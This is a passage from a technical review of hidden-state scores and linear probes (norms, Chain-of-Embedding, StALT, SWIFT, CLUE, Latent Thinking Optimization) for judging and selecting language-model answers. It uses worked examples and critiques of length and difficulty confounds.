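AIME is an American mathematics competition, and the 2024 set has 30 problems, so the gain from 60.0% to 66.7% is two more correct answers. The standard error at accuracy near 60% is about 9 percentage points, so this gain alone is weak evidence of an improvement. The MMLU-Pro result is much stronger evidence. That test has 12,032 questions, and a gain of 3.5 points on the full set is about 420 more correct answers. All seven models in the main comparison gained on it, by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

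Some of the other gains depend on the choice of baseline. The paper gives Qwen3-4B's GPQA baseline as 48.9% in the selection results but 50.2% elsewhere, and the gain disappears against the higher figure. It gives the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's MMLU-Pro baseline as 39.8% in one place and 59.3% in another. The results table also labels the baseline as the mean of eight runs, while the text describes it as the answer with the highest average log-probability, which would be harder to beat.

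The comparison with DeepConf is hard to interpret. On MMLU-Pro, weighted voting scored 6.8 points lower than an average single answer, which is odd because pooling answers usually helps. The settings may not have suited the task. Simpler comparisons would be an ordinary majority vote over the same eight answers, or picking the longest or shortest one.

### Summed and averaged norms

The selection score sums over tokens, so its most basic problem is that it favours long answers. A 200-token answer with an average norm of 10 (a sum of 2,000) beats a 100-token answer with an average norm of 12 (a sum of 1,200). If typical norms differ by 5% between answers while lengths differ by a factor of two, the sum ranks answers almost entirely by length.

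*The Tell-Tale Norm* itself gives evidence that this happens between tasks. AIME and GPQA questions accumulated two to three times as much total norm as grade-school arithmetic, which the paper attributes to longer chains of reasoning. It describes the total as a proxy for the amount of reasoning.

Whether length explains the selection results depends on what the researchers computed, and the paper defines the score in three ways. The main text uses the sum S over tokens and layers given earlier. Appendix I adds up the heights of norm peaks, using only the last third of the tokens and the deepest quarter of the layers. A peak is an unusually large norm, by default one that lies above the upper quartile by at least 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. Appendix J gives the default as the number of peaks divided by the number of tokens, and compares it with other rules on Qwen3-4B:

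| Rule for choosing | Grows directly with length? | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (average) | – | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| Peaks per token (default) | No | 66.7 | 71.4 |
| Number of peaks | Yes | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| Sum of norms | Yes | 66.7 | 72.1 |
| Middle layers only | Not stated | 61.7 | 68.4 |

The headline accuracies match the row for peaks per token, not the formula in the main text. If that row is labeled correctly, length cannot fully explain the accuracies, because the rule divides by length and still helps. The plain sum's success is harder to explain. The researchers stopped every answer at 16,384 tokens, and an answer cut off there usually has no final result but has one of the largest sums. Either few answers reached the limit or the score in the plain-sum row differs from the published formula.

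Averaging removes the direct effect of length, but a decisive step of 20 tokens in a 5,000-token answer then hardly changes the mean. Counting peaks per token has the same weakness, since adding ordinary text to an answer lowers its score.

Selecting answers by norm also lowered accuracy on some tasks that require little reasoning. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 28.8% to 26.8% on NQ-Open, a test of short factual questions, and from 46.1% to 44.3% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The paper suggests that a large norm can indicate overthinking when a question only requires recall. Its impact statement describes the signal as "internal deliberation intensity rather than absolute factual correctness". That is a reasonable description of the evidence, and it claims less than saying that a high norm marks a good answer.

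In two further experiments, the researchers raised the norm on purpose. In the first, they repeated a layer's computation whenever they detected a peak. A single repeat raised Qwen3-4B's AIME 2024 accuracy from 60.0% to 66.7%, but allowing eight lowered it to 36.7%. In a related test on Qwen3-1.7B, the norm grew rapidly with each repeat. In the second experiment, they steered the model by adding earlier high-norm states to the current hidden state. On AIME 2025, steering alone reached 60.8% and norm selection alone reached 60.0%, but the two together reached only 50.0%, below the unmodified model's 56.7%. According to the paper, this happens because steering changes the distribution of norms that selection relies on. Neither experiment trained the model, but in both, a larger norm stopped being a useful sign once something other than ordinary reasoning had produced it.

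### Movement from layer to layer

The norm measures a single hidden state, whereas Chain-of-Embedding follows the hidden state through the network. To compute it, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, first average an answer's hidden states over its tokens at each layer. This gives one vector per layer, from the embedding h₀ to the final state h_L. For each step between neighbouring layers they compute the distance M between the two vectors and the angle A between them. Their first score, CoE-R, is

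CoE-R = average over steps of (M / M_total − A / A_total),

where M_total and A_total are the distance and angle between h₀ and h_L. A path that makes a detour in distance scores higher, while one that turns back and forth in direction scores lower.

Suppose the vectors have two entries and the network has two layers. A path from (3, 0) through (3, 4) to (0, 4) has steps of length 4 and 3, and the direct distance is 5. Dividing each step by the direct distance gives ratios of 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to 1.4. The two angles add up to the total angle of 90 degrees, so the angle ratios add up to 1. The score is (1.4 − 1) / 2 = 0.2. The straight path through (1.5, 2) has the same endpoints and scores 0.

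A second version, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow of length M pointing at angle A, averages the arrows and takes the length of the result. Unlike CoE-R, it does not divide by the total distance, so multiplying every hidden state by ten raises CoE-C tenfold but leaves CoE-R unchanged. CoE-C therefore keeps information about the norm that CoE-R discards.

Wang and colleagues motivate the method by analogy with human thought, in which careful deliberation takes a less direct route than a quick guess. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the hidden states of correct answers took longer detours through the layers and turned less, on tests of mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and reading. Across seven models and two mathematics datasets, CoE-R had a reported average AUROC of 0.694, compared with 0.661 for output entropy, the best of ten baselines. But on Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.384, which is worse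 than guessing, while CoE-C reached 0.772.

The direction is also unreliable in later models. Furuya and Tanimura computed CoE-R for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and got an AUROC of 0.29. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.71, but only someone with labelled answers would know to reverse it.

### Movement from token to token

Furuya and Tanimura's own score, StALT, measures how much the hidden state changes between neighbouring tokens. It gives more weight to layers that change the current token's vector a lot:

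StALT = average over tokens t of Σ_ℓ W(ℓ, t) × ‖h(ℓ, t) − h(ℓ, t−1)‖.

The weights W(ℓ, t) come from a softmax over the layer changes ‖h(ℓ, t) − h(ℓ−1, t)‖, and the average removes the direct effect of length. In practice, the softmax nearly always puts almost all the weight on one layer. If two layers change the vector by 20 and 30, the second gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of the first. Consistent with this, replacing the softmax with a hard choice of the layer with the largest change left AUROC on MATH-500 the same to four decimals in all three Qwen3 models.

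This makes it important to know which layer shows the largest change. The researchers extracted the states with Hugging Face's Transformers library, whose last hidden state for Qwen3 has already passed through the final normalisation. If they used the library's list of hidden states unchanged, the largest "layer change" may often be the effect of that normalisation. Chain-of-Embedding would have a similar problem, because CoE-R divides by the distance to the last state.

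The table gives AUROC values on MATH-500. The token-count and entropy columns assume that shorter and more certain answers are better.

| Model | Token count | Entropy | StALT | CoE-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
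| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

StALT works reasonably well in the first five models, which write out long reasoning, and barely at all in the last two. Counting tokens works as well or better in six of the seven. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, StALT beat the token count by 0.04 in both of the larger Qwen3 models. Furuya and Tanimura also divided Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 answers into groups of similar length, and StALT remained predictive within the groups. StALT therefore seems to contain some information besides length, though in most models not enough to beat the token count.

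Shorter answers were more often correct in every model in the table, so a sum of norms, which grows with length, should tend to favour wrong answers. This did not harm norm selection, possibly because the two experiments make different comparisons. Furuya and Tanimura pool answers to different questions, and hard questions produce both longer answers and more errors. Norm selection compares answers to the same question, where the relation between length and correctness may be weaker or even reversed.

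The same difference limits most of the evidence for these scores. Of the results on norms, layer movement and token movement, only the selection experiments in *The Tell-Tale Norm* test whether a score ranks right answers above wrong ones for the same question. The paper also compares responses to the same question with and without reasoning, but that comparison is between styles of response, not between right and wrong answers. Chain-of-Embedding was tested on one answer per question across a dataset. Furuya and Tanimura generated five sets of answers, so they could have computed AUROC within each question, but they report only the average of five AUROCs, each pooled across questions. Their score had an AUROC of 0.69 for Qwen3-1.7B on the first quarter of each answer, compared with 0.78 on the whole answer. A signal that appears so early could come from the difficulty of the question.

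On GSM8K, the hidden state's change of direction alone predicts correctness about as well as StALT does. A version of StALT based on cosine similarity had AUROC values of 0.19, 0.17 and 0.16 for the three Qwen3 models. High cosine similarity means that the direction has hardly changed, so if correct answers involve more movement, the AUROC should be below 0.5. Reversing the score gives 0.81, 0.83 and 0.84, compared with StALT's 0.82, 0.84 and 0.81. Furuya and Tanimura conclude from the values below 0.5 that the information lies mainly in how far the hidden state moves and much less in its change of direction, but this is doubtful.

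Fine-tuning produced the most worrying result for anyone considering StALT as a reward. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to a set of mathematics problems and tested it on the same problems, accuracy rose slightly while StALT fell steadily. Adding parts of a worked solution to the prompt also raised accuracy, and lowered StALT for both correct and incorrect answers. On GPQA-Diamond, turning on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode raised accuracy but lowered StALT. Furuya and Tanimura mention reinforcement learning as a possible use, but say that any reward built on StALT needs validation against external criteria.

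### Movement across the turns of a conversation

Length causes a similar problem when a model works as an agent, exchanging messages with a user and calling tools. In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) took one hidden state per turn from a middle layer, at the last token of the user's message. They measured the cosine between successive moves of this vector, which is 1 when the moves have the same direction and −1 when the second reverses the first. The average cosine was lower in failed episodes for all six combinations of task and model, but only by 0.03 to 0.15. The states also spread out more over time in successful episodes, although the difference was not statistically significant for either model on an airline-booking task.

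Failed episodes were systematically longer, because agents retried steps or got stuck, and a longer path accumulates more variance whether or not the task succeeds. Liang and colleagues therefore index the measurements by turn, which allows them to compare turn 5 of a success with turn 5 of a failure. This helps with the turn-by-turn curves, but the reported gaps in direction are differences between averages over whole episodes, which still cover more turns when an episode fails. If agents reverse direction more often late in a conversation, length could still explain part of the gap.

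## Training a probe to score answers and choosing among them

Researchers can use labelled answers to fit a probe as well as to check a norm or movement score. The procedure is short, but small decisions in it determine whether the probe identifies good answers or only easy questions.

### From sampled answers to a fitted probe

The model first answers questions whose answers can be checked. Guo and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 6,000 questions for every dataset they studied. The sampling temperature, which sets how random the answers are, should match the temperature used when the probe is later applied, because it also changes the hidden states. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 and chose their probes' settings again, and the best layer changed for one of their two models.

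The number of answers per question affects what a probe can learn. Xi and colleagues fitted their Qwen3-14B probe on 9,987 answers to about 10,000 trivia questions, or roughly one answer each. A probe can do well on such data by recognising easy questions, because the data never includes both a right and a wrong answer to the same question. *LUMOS* (2026) uses one correct and one wrong answer per question, so the question alone doesn't predict the label. This pairing should suit best-of-N and GRPO better, because both compare answers to the same question.

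A verifier or a grading model then labels each answer 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. Guo and colleagues used a program that accepts "6/5" and "1.2" as the same answer. Xi and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model as the grader and found one real grading error when they audited 200 graded answers.

Storing one vector of 4,096 two-byte entries for each of 48,000 answers takes about 0.4 gigabytes. Saving the vectors for every layer and token of 200-token answers would take about 2.5 terabytes, so it is better to select layers and tokens, or to average over tokens, before saving.

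Standardising subtracts each entry's training average and divides by its standard deviation. Fitting penalises large weights. Without standardising, an entry that ranges over hundreds could dominate the score with a tiny weight, because an entry that ranges over hundredths would need a large, heavily penalised weight to match it.

Fitting then minimises

average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²,

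where y is the label and p = σ(w·x + b) is the probe's probability for the standardised hidden state x. The penalty λ discourages the probe from relying on chance patterns. Xi and colleagues tried eleven penalty strengths at every layer, and the best one for Qwen3-14B was 200 times as strong as the best one for Ministral-3-8B. A value borrowed from another model may therefore be far off.

All answers to one question have to be in the training data or all in the test data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) divides questions into five folds because hidden states from one reasoning chain are strongly correlated. If half of a question's eight answers were in the training set, the probe could learn that this question usually ends in failure and use that to score well on the other half. Choosing the layer and the penalty requires a third group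 of questions for validation.

Suppose that the finished probe has weights w = (0.4, 1.2, −0.6) and b = −0.5. The training averages were (50, 1, 0) and the standard deviations (10, 0.5, 2). A new answer has the hidden state (60, 1.5, −2):

x = ((60 − 50)/10, (1.5 − 1)/0.5, (−2 − 0)/2) = (1, 1, −1)

z = 0.4 × 1 + 1.2 × 1 + (−0.6) × (−1) − 0.5 = 1.7

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.7)) = 0.85

A second answer has hidden state (70, 1, 0), which standardises to (2, 0, 0) and gives z = 0.3 and p = 0.57. It scores lower than the first answer even though its norm is larger (70 against 60), because standardising keeps the large first entry from dominating.

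### Calibrating the score

A score of 0.85 is calibrated if about 85% of the answers that receive it are correct. Researchers often balance the training set so that half of its answers are correct, which makes the scores too high when the policy is right less than half the time. If the policy is right 20% of the time, the odds of a correct answer are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 instead of 1, so the odds for each score must be multiplied by 0.25. The first answer's odds fall from 5.5 to 1.4, and its probability falls from 0.85 to 0.58. The second answer's probability falls from 0.57 to 0.25.

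Calibration keeps the two answers in the same order, so it doesn't change which one best-of-N picks. But it matters to anyone who reads the score as a probability. It can also change GRPO's advantages, because it moves some scores more than others.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped into ten bins by score, and ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean score and its share of correct answers, weighted by bin size. For Qwen3-14B, Xi and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.015 on new trivia questions and between 0.014 and 0.078 on three other factual tests. The confidence the model stated in words had an ECE of 0.178 to 0.661 on the same four tests. On MATH-500, the probe's scores were still useful for ranking answers but were not accurate as probabilities, so a new type of task needs new calibration data.

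### Which layers, which tokens and how large a probe

The choice of layer matters little on questions similar to the training set. Guo and colleagues' classifier was roughly 80% accurate on MATH at every layer. Xi and colleagues used probes at each of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers to pick trivia answers, and accuracy stayed between 74.8% and 77.8%. For other kinds of questions, the middle layers are safer. Xi and colleagues' probes had the best ranking and calibration at about 60 to 65% of the model's depth, and results on unfamiliar tests got worse in layers closer to the output.

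*LUMOS* picks the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set. This is sensible, but many candidates may score almost the same. Xi and colleagues examined 40 settings per model that performed almost equally well on trivia validation data. For Qwen3-14B, the worst of the 40 had an expected calibration error of 0.164 on another factual test, about twice that of the setting they chose. A small validation set from the intended task would help to choose among such settings.

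Giving a scorer hidden states from more layers improves its accuracy little. When Guo and colleagues reduced their scorer for Llama-3.1-8B from 33 sets of hidden states to four, its average accuracy over three mathematics datasets fell from 74.6% to 74.5%.

The choice of token has a larger effect. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) fits a probe to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code. The probe predicts whether the first attempt will pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. This is useful for deciding which tasks to attempt, but it can't help choose among attempts at the same task, because they all share the same hidden state at that token and get the same score. The within-question AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5.

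A score for choosing answers has to use hidden states that come later. Xi and colleagues compared seven positions and settled on the last token before the final answer, after the model has finished reasoning. It was the only position that worked reliably across models, datasets and temperatures. The alternative is to average over tokens, which keeps information from the whole solution but dilutes any decisive step. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, compared three averages, and Xie and colleagues tested last-token against averaged read-outs for rubric judging. These are the AUROC values that Du and colleagues found:

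| Tokens averaged | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | Programming (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 0.742 | 0.595 | 0.742 |
| Last 10 | 0.863 | 0.644 | 0.773 |
| All | 0.884 | 0.671 | 0.807 |

Du and colleagues use a two-layer transformer as their classifier rather than a linear probe. Its stated dimensions imply about 600 million weights, over 2,000 times as many as Guo and colleagues' scorer for Llama-3.1-8B. Such a network can use the order of the layers and combinations of entries that a weighted sum misses. Du and colleagues report similar results with other configurations, but they don't compare the network with a linear probe on the same answers. With a few thousand labels, a linear probe is the better starting point because it is easier to fit and inspect.

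Guo and colleagues' accuracy was still rising with more labels at 6,000 questions with eight answers each. Du and colleagues had only 374 training problems for programming and compensated by using 50 answers per problem. Extra answers help a probe compare attempts at familiar problems, but they don't add new kinds of problem to its training data. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that in earlier work, probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, but failed across very different ones.

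### A linear reward model with token weights

Guo and colleagues call their scorer SWIFT. It rates every token and then averages the ratings. For each token t, it joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector and computes two weighted sums. One is a reward r(t). The other passes through a sigmoid to become a gate g(t) between 0 and 1, which sets how much the token counts. The answer's score is

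R = Σ g(t) r(t) / Σ g(t).

Suppose three tokens have rewards of 2, −1 and 0.5 and gates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. The score is 1.95/1.5 = 1.3, whereas a plain average of the rewards would be 0.5. Each weighted sum is linear, but gating makes the overall score nonlinear. On MATH, gating raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.5%, averaged over three models and three values of N. Guo and colleagues fitted the rewards and gates together with the cross-entropy loss given above, and stopped training once the loss on held-out training data had not improved for three passes. A loss that compares pairs of answers did about as well, at 57.0%.

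In the published examples, the largest contributions to the score come from numbers and mathematical symbols, the words "answer" and "boxed", and the marker that ends the answer. Information about the result would naturally collect at these tokens, but they are also where a finished answer differs from one cut off at the 1,024-token limit, so SWIFT may partly detect whether an answer is complete. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) illustrates this problem with a probe that chose among four answers to each question. The probe picked a correct answer for 34 of 39 questions, while a selector that used only length and formatting did so for 35.

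Guo and colleagues tested SWIFT against six published reward models. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH, with answers by Llama-3.1-8B, and on AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, with answers by Ministral-8B. A single answer is right 47.2% of the time on MATH and 56.6% on AQuA-RAT.

| Scorer | MATH, N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | AQuA-RAT, N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
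| SWIFT | 55.4 | 59.4 | 62.6 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 78.0 |
| Skywork, 8B | 52.2 | 52.4 | 53.4 | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| Eurus, 7B | 50.8 | 52.0 | 52.2 | 48.4 | 34.6 | 27.2 |
| Eurus, fine-tuned | 51.8 | 53.0 | 50.2 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 71.0 |

With 500 test questions, each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so SWIFT's lead at N = 64 is larger than chance would explain. But the comparison with the published reward models favors SWIFT, because Guo and colleagues trained it separately for each dataset and each answering model, while the published models had to score unfamiliar answers. Eurus fine-tuned on the same answers is a fairer comparison, and SWIFT beat it by an average of 6.4 points on MATH but only 0.6 on GSM8K. That fine-tuning was light, adjusting only a small set of added weights.

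The main results also don't include a majority vote, which picks the most common final answer among the N samples and needs no labels. It is the obvious baseline for mathematics.

A version of SWIFT that uses only the model's output logits averaged 52.8% on MATH, compared with 45.7% for single answers and 57.5% for full SWIFT. The logits alone therefore provide about 60% of the gain. The rest may come from information in the hidden states that isn't in the logits, or from having more inputs.

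If the hidden states are already in memory, SWIFT needs about half a million arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 15 billion for an 8-billion-parameter reward model. It also needed only 48,000 labelled answers per dataset, whereas the published reward models used between 160,000 and 1.5 million. However, it works only for the model whose hidden states it was trained on.

Guo and colleagues also combined the two kinds of scorer by rescaling both scores to run from 0 to 1 within each group of answers and averaging them. This improved accuracy on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT but not noticeably on MATH, where SWIFT was already well ahead.

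### CLUE: distance from past successes and failures

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies answers without fitted weights. It applies to models that write their reasoning between two markers. At each layer, it subtracts the hidden state at the opening marker from the one at the closing marker. The difference, Δ, represents what changed during the reasoning. The researchers averaged Δ over 10,000 correct answers to get a success centre, S, and over 10,000 wrong answers to get a failure centre, F. CLUE classifies a new answer by which centre is closer to its Δ, using Euclidean distance averaged over layers.

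They call this training-free, but it needs as many labels as a probe. With a single layer it even is a linear probe, because

‖Δ − F‖² − ‖Δ − S‖² = 2(S − F)·Δ + ‖F‖² − ‖S‖²,

which is a weighted sum of Δ's entries plus a constant. The weights are the difference between the two centres. Averaging distances over several layers makes the rule slightly nonlinear, and gives more influence to late layers, where hidden states are longer. That growth may also explain part of another finding, that the two centres move further apart with depth.

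To choose among answers, CLUE ignores the failure centre and prefers the answer closest to S. This can contradict its own classification. Let S = (4, 1) and F = (1, 3):

| Δ of the answer | Distance to S | Distance to F | Classified as | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 1.41 | 2.24 | correct | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2.24 | 1.41 | wrong | 2 |
| (8, 0) | 4.12 | 7.62 | correct | 3 |

The third answer lies clearly on the success side, but it ranks last because it is unusual. Ranking by the difference between the two distances would avoid this.

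As a classifier, CLUE reached 80.9% accuracy on AIME 2024 answers by Nemotron-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Only 45% of those answers were correct, so always predicting "wrong" would score 55%. CLUE reached a similar 81.1% on answers by the stronger Polaris-4B, but 79.2% of those were correct, so always predicting "correct" would score almost as high.

Liang and colleagues then ranked 64 answers per question. They report the accuracy of CLUE's top answer and of a majority vote among its top 16:

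| Model and test | Random answer | Majority of 64 | CLUE's top answer | Majority of top 16 | Any of 64 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, GPQA | 41.9 | 44.4 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 83.8 |
| Polaris-4B, GPQA | 55.2 | 56.6 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 54.9 | 61.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 | 94.9 |

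The first row is the main result, a gain over majority voting of four problems out of 30. CLUE's ranking shows much less sign of being useful on GPQA, whose science questions are unlike the mathematics used to build the centres. There, the Polaris-4B answer that CLUE ranked first was right less often than a random one. CLUE therefore works better as a filter before a vote than as a way to pick a single answer.

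The evidence for two other claims is weak. Liang and colleagues found that CLUE worked poorly on two models trained by imitating solutions and better on two trained with reinforcement learning. They suggest that learning from failures makes wrong reasoning easier to detect. This is plausible, but they cite improvements from using one model's hidden states to rank another model's answers, and each improvement amounts to about one AIME problem. CLUE's accuracy with new centres was only 60.4% and 59.2% for the two models tested on a broader set of questions from physics, law, finance and the humanities. For the smaller model, the paper's table lists 1,263 and 2,737 answers, apparently the correct and the wrong ones. If so, always predicting "wrong" would be right 68% of the time. The conference version, *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2026), claims "measurable geometric differences"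 between correct and incorrect solutions, which fits the results better than the earlier claim that correctness is "geometrically separable".

### Latent Thinking Optimization: scoring the steps of a recurrent model

Du and colleagues began with Huginn-3.5B, a recurrent-depth model that passes each hidden state through the same block repeatedly, 32 times by default. They call the hidden states after each pass a latent thought. The process starts from random noise, so repeated runs on one question can end in different answers.

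Their classifier averages the hidden states over tokens after each pass, which leaves a sequence of 32 vectors. The two-layer transformer processes this sequence and outputs the probability r that the answer is correct. Latent Thinking Optimization (LTO) then samples N runs and repeatedly draws one of them at random, accepting it with probability

exp((r − r_max) / β),

where r_max is the highest score among the N. Suppose three runs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. With β = 0.1, the acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.37 and 0.02, so LTO ends up with the first run 72% of the time, the second 27% and the third 1%. As β approaches zero, the method becomes best-of-N. A larger β keeps the choice closer to the model's own distribution.

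With N = 20, LTO raised Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K from 32.6% to 38.5%, while majority voting reached 33.3%. The two Chain-of-Embedding scores reached 33.0% and 32.4%, so they were no better than a random pick.

On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, the classifier's AUROC was 0.987, but accuracy rose only from 51.7% to 53.8% because the choice of answer could matter on few problems. Of the 1,000 test problems, Huginn answered 486 correctly in every sample and 454 wrongly in every sample, which left 60 with both correct and wrong answers. A random pick would be right on about 31 of those 60, while LTO's overall accuracy implies that it was right on about 52. The classifier was therefore good at comparing answers to the same question.

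Du and colleagues applied the same method to ordinary language models by treating each layer as a step. It raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 36.8% to 56.5%, compared with 52.9% for majority voting. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GPQA from 34.7% to 49.0%, compared with 36.8% for majority voting. To vary the hidden states, the researchers put a different worked example into the prompt for each sample, so some of the gain may come from recognising which example helped. Scoring adds little time. For Huginn, generating a GSM8K answer took 39.5 seconds and scoring it took 0.08.

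The paper also proves that LTO's accuracy differs from what a perfect classifier would achieve by at most √(4ε/β), where ε is the classifier's largest error on any sample. This bound has little practical use. With β = 0.1, it falls below 1, the largest possible difference, only if ε is below 0.025, but a single wrong answer scored 0.6 makes ε at least 0.6. A high AUROC doesn't ensure a small ε, because AUROC measures how often the classifier ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, while ε depends only on its worst error.

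### What happens as N grows

On factual questions, Xi and colleagues' probe had a within-question AUROC of only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, well below its pooled AUROC on most tests. With 32 answers per question from Qwen3-14B, the results in percent were:

| Test | Probe's top answer | Majority vote | Any of 32 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8 | 77.1 | 87.9 |
| EntityQuestions | 31.5 | 30.6 | 44.7 |
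| NQ-Open | 45.8 | 49.2 | 69.5 |
| SimpleQA | 7.4 | 7.7 | 24.6 |

On TriviaQA, doubling N from 16 to 32 left the probe's accuracy at 77.8%, although the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 86.0% to 87.9%. This result is weaker than those of SWIFT and LTO. One likely reason is that a factual answer contains little reasoning that could reveal a mistake. Another is that the probe was trained on a set that led it to compare questions rather than answers.

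A larger N can also do harm, because the top answer may have scored highest only through a scorer error, and the largest such error tends to grow with the number of answers. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are wrong but contain something that gives them a top score. The chance that the candidates include at least one of these answers is 4% for N = 4, 15% for N = 16 and 47% for N = 64, and whenever they do, a wrong answer is chosen.

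The results for Eurus on AQuA-RAT follow this pattern. Accuracy was 56.6% for a single answer and fell to 48.4%, 34.6% and then 27.2% as N rose to 64, so the answers Eurus scored highest were mostly wrong. SWIFT improved over the same range, probably because it was trained on the same model's answers to the same kind of question. But its accuracy with Llama-3.2-3B on MATH fell from 54.6% at N = 16 to 53.6% at N = 64, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

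Du and colleagues say this danger is why they use the parameter β, and argue that plain best-of-N works well only with a nearly perfect classifier. But in their own experiments, LTO beat the base model even at β = 0.001, where it is almost the same as best-of-N.

How hard best-of-N presses on a score has an exact limit. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the chosen answers and the model's ordinary ones. It is the average, over chosen answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made them. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. If no two answers tie, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 before selection. The best of N has density N·u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 answers must all score lower. The average of log u under this density is −1/N, so

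KL = log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Ties can only reduce the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound in general. With natural logarithms, it gives 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. Each further doubling of N adds about 0.7 and doubles the compute needed for sampling.

The bound limits how far selection can move the distribution. It is the same for every score, and whether the move helps depends on the quality of the score. Selection also cannot make any answer more than N times as likely as before, so with N = 64, an answer that the model writes once in a million attempts stays rarer than one in 15,000. Reinforcement learning has no such cap because each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, so a rare answer that the probe overrates can become common.

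## Checking what the score adds to length, difficulty and output confidence

A probe that only detects how hard a question is can reach a high AUROC and still be useless as a reward, because reinforcement learning compares answers to the same question. Suppose a model gets one question right 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and it writes 100 answers to each. A score that depends only on the question is 0.9 for every answer to the first and 0.1 for every answer to the second. The 100 correct and 100 wrong answers form 10,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in 8,100 pairs and lower in 100, and the other 1,800 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90. Within either question every pair is a tie, so the within-question AUROC is 0.50.

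In GRPO, this score would give every rollout in a group the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from it. A real probe's score also varies slightly with the wording of each answer, and GRPO would amplify that noise.

### Comparing answers to the same question

The direct check is to sample several answers per question, keep the questions with both right and wrong answers, and count how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. The results usually need wide error bars. A question with four right answers out of eight contributes 16 right-wrong pairs, but these all come from the same eight answers, so researchers should resample whole questions when they estimate the uncertainty. A strong model also gives wrong answers to few questions, so few can be used.

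In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin ran this check on a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same layers four times, mainly using synthetic logic puzzles. A linear probe read the hidden states only up to the 48th token of each answer, and Kirin left out answers that had stated a conclusion by then. Tests on a second version of the model and on GSM8K used slightly different cut-offs.

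| Test | Pairs | Right answer scores higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, held-out questions | 73 | 74% | 64–83% |
| Logic puzzles, all questions | 237 | 71% | 65–77% |
| Same puzzles, second version of the model | 102 | 57% | 46–67% |
| GSM8K | 253 | 53% | 45–61% |

On the 73 held-out pairs, a baseline of token confidence and facts about the question ranked 52% correctly, so the probe's 74% reflects something about the answers, largely when they state their conclusion. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same stretch of text ranked 76% of all the pairs correctly, slightly more than the probe. As a reward, this probe would probably favour answers that take longer to reach a conclusion, whether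 or not the conclusion is right. The last two intervals in the table include 50%, so those tests don't show whether there is a useful signal.

### Length

Length is the simplest alternative explanation for a score's accuracy, and prompt length and answer length need separate checks. Carlo Di Cicco's *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* compared a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt with prompt length alone, and the probe predicted correctness better (0.881 against 0.657).

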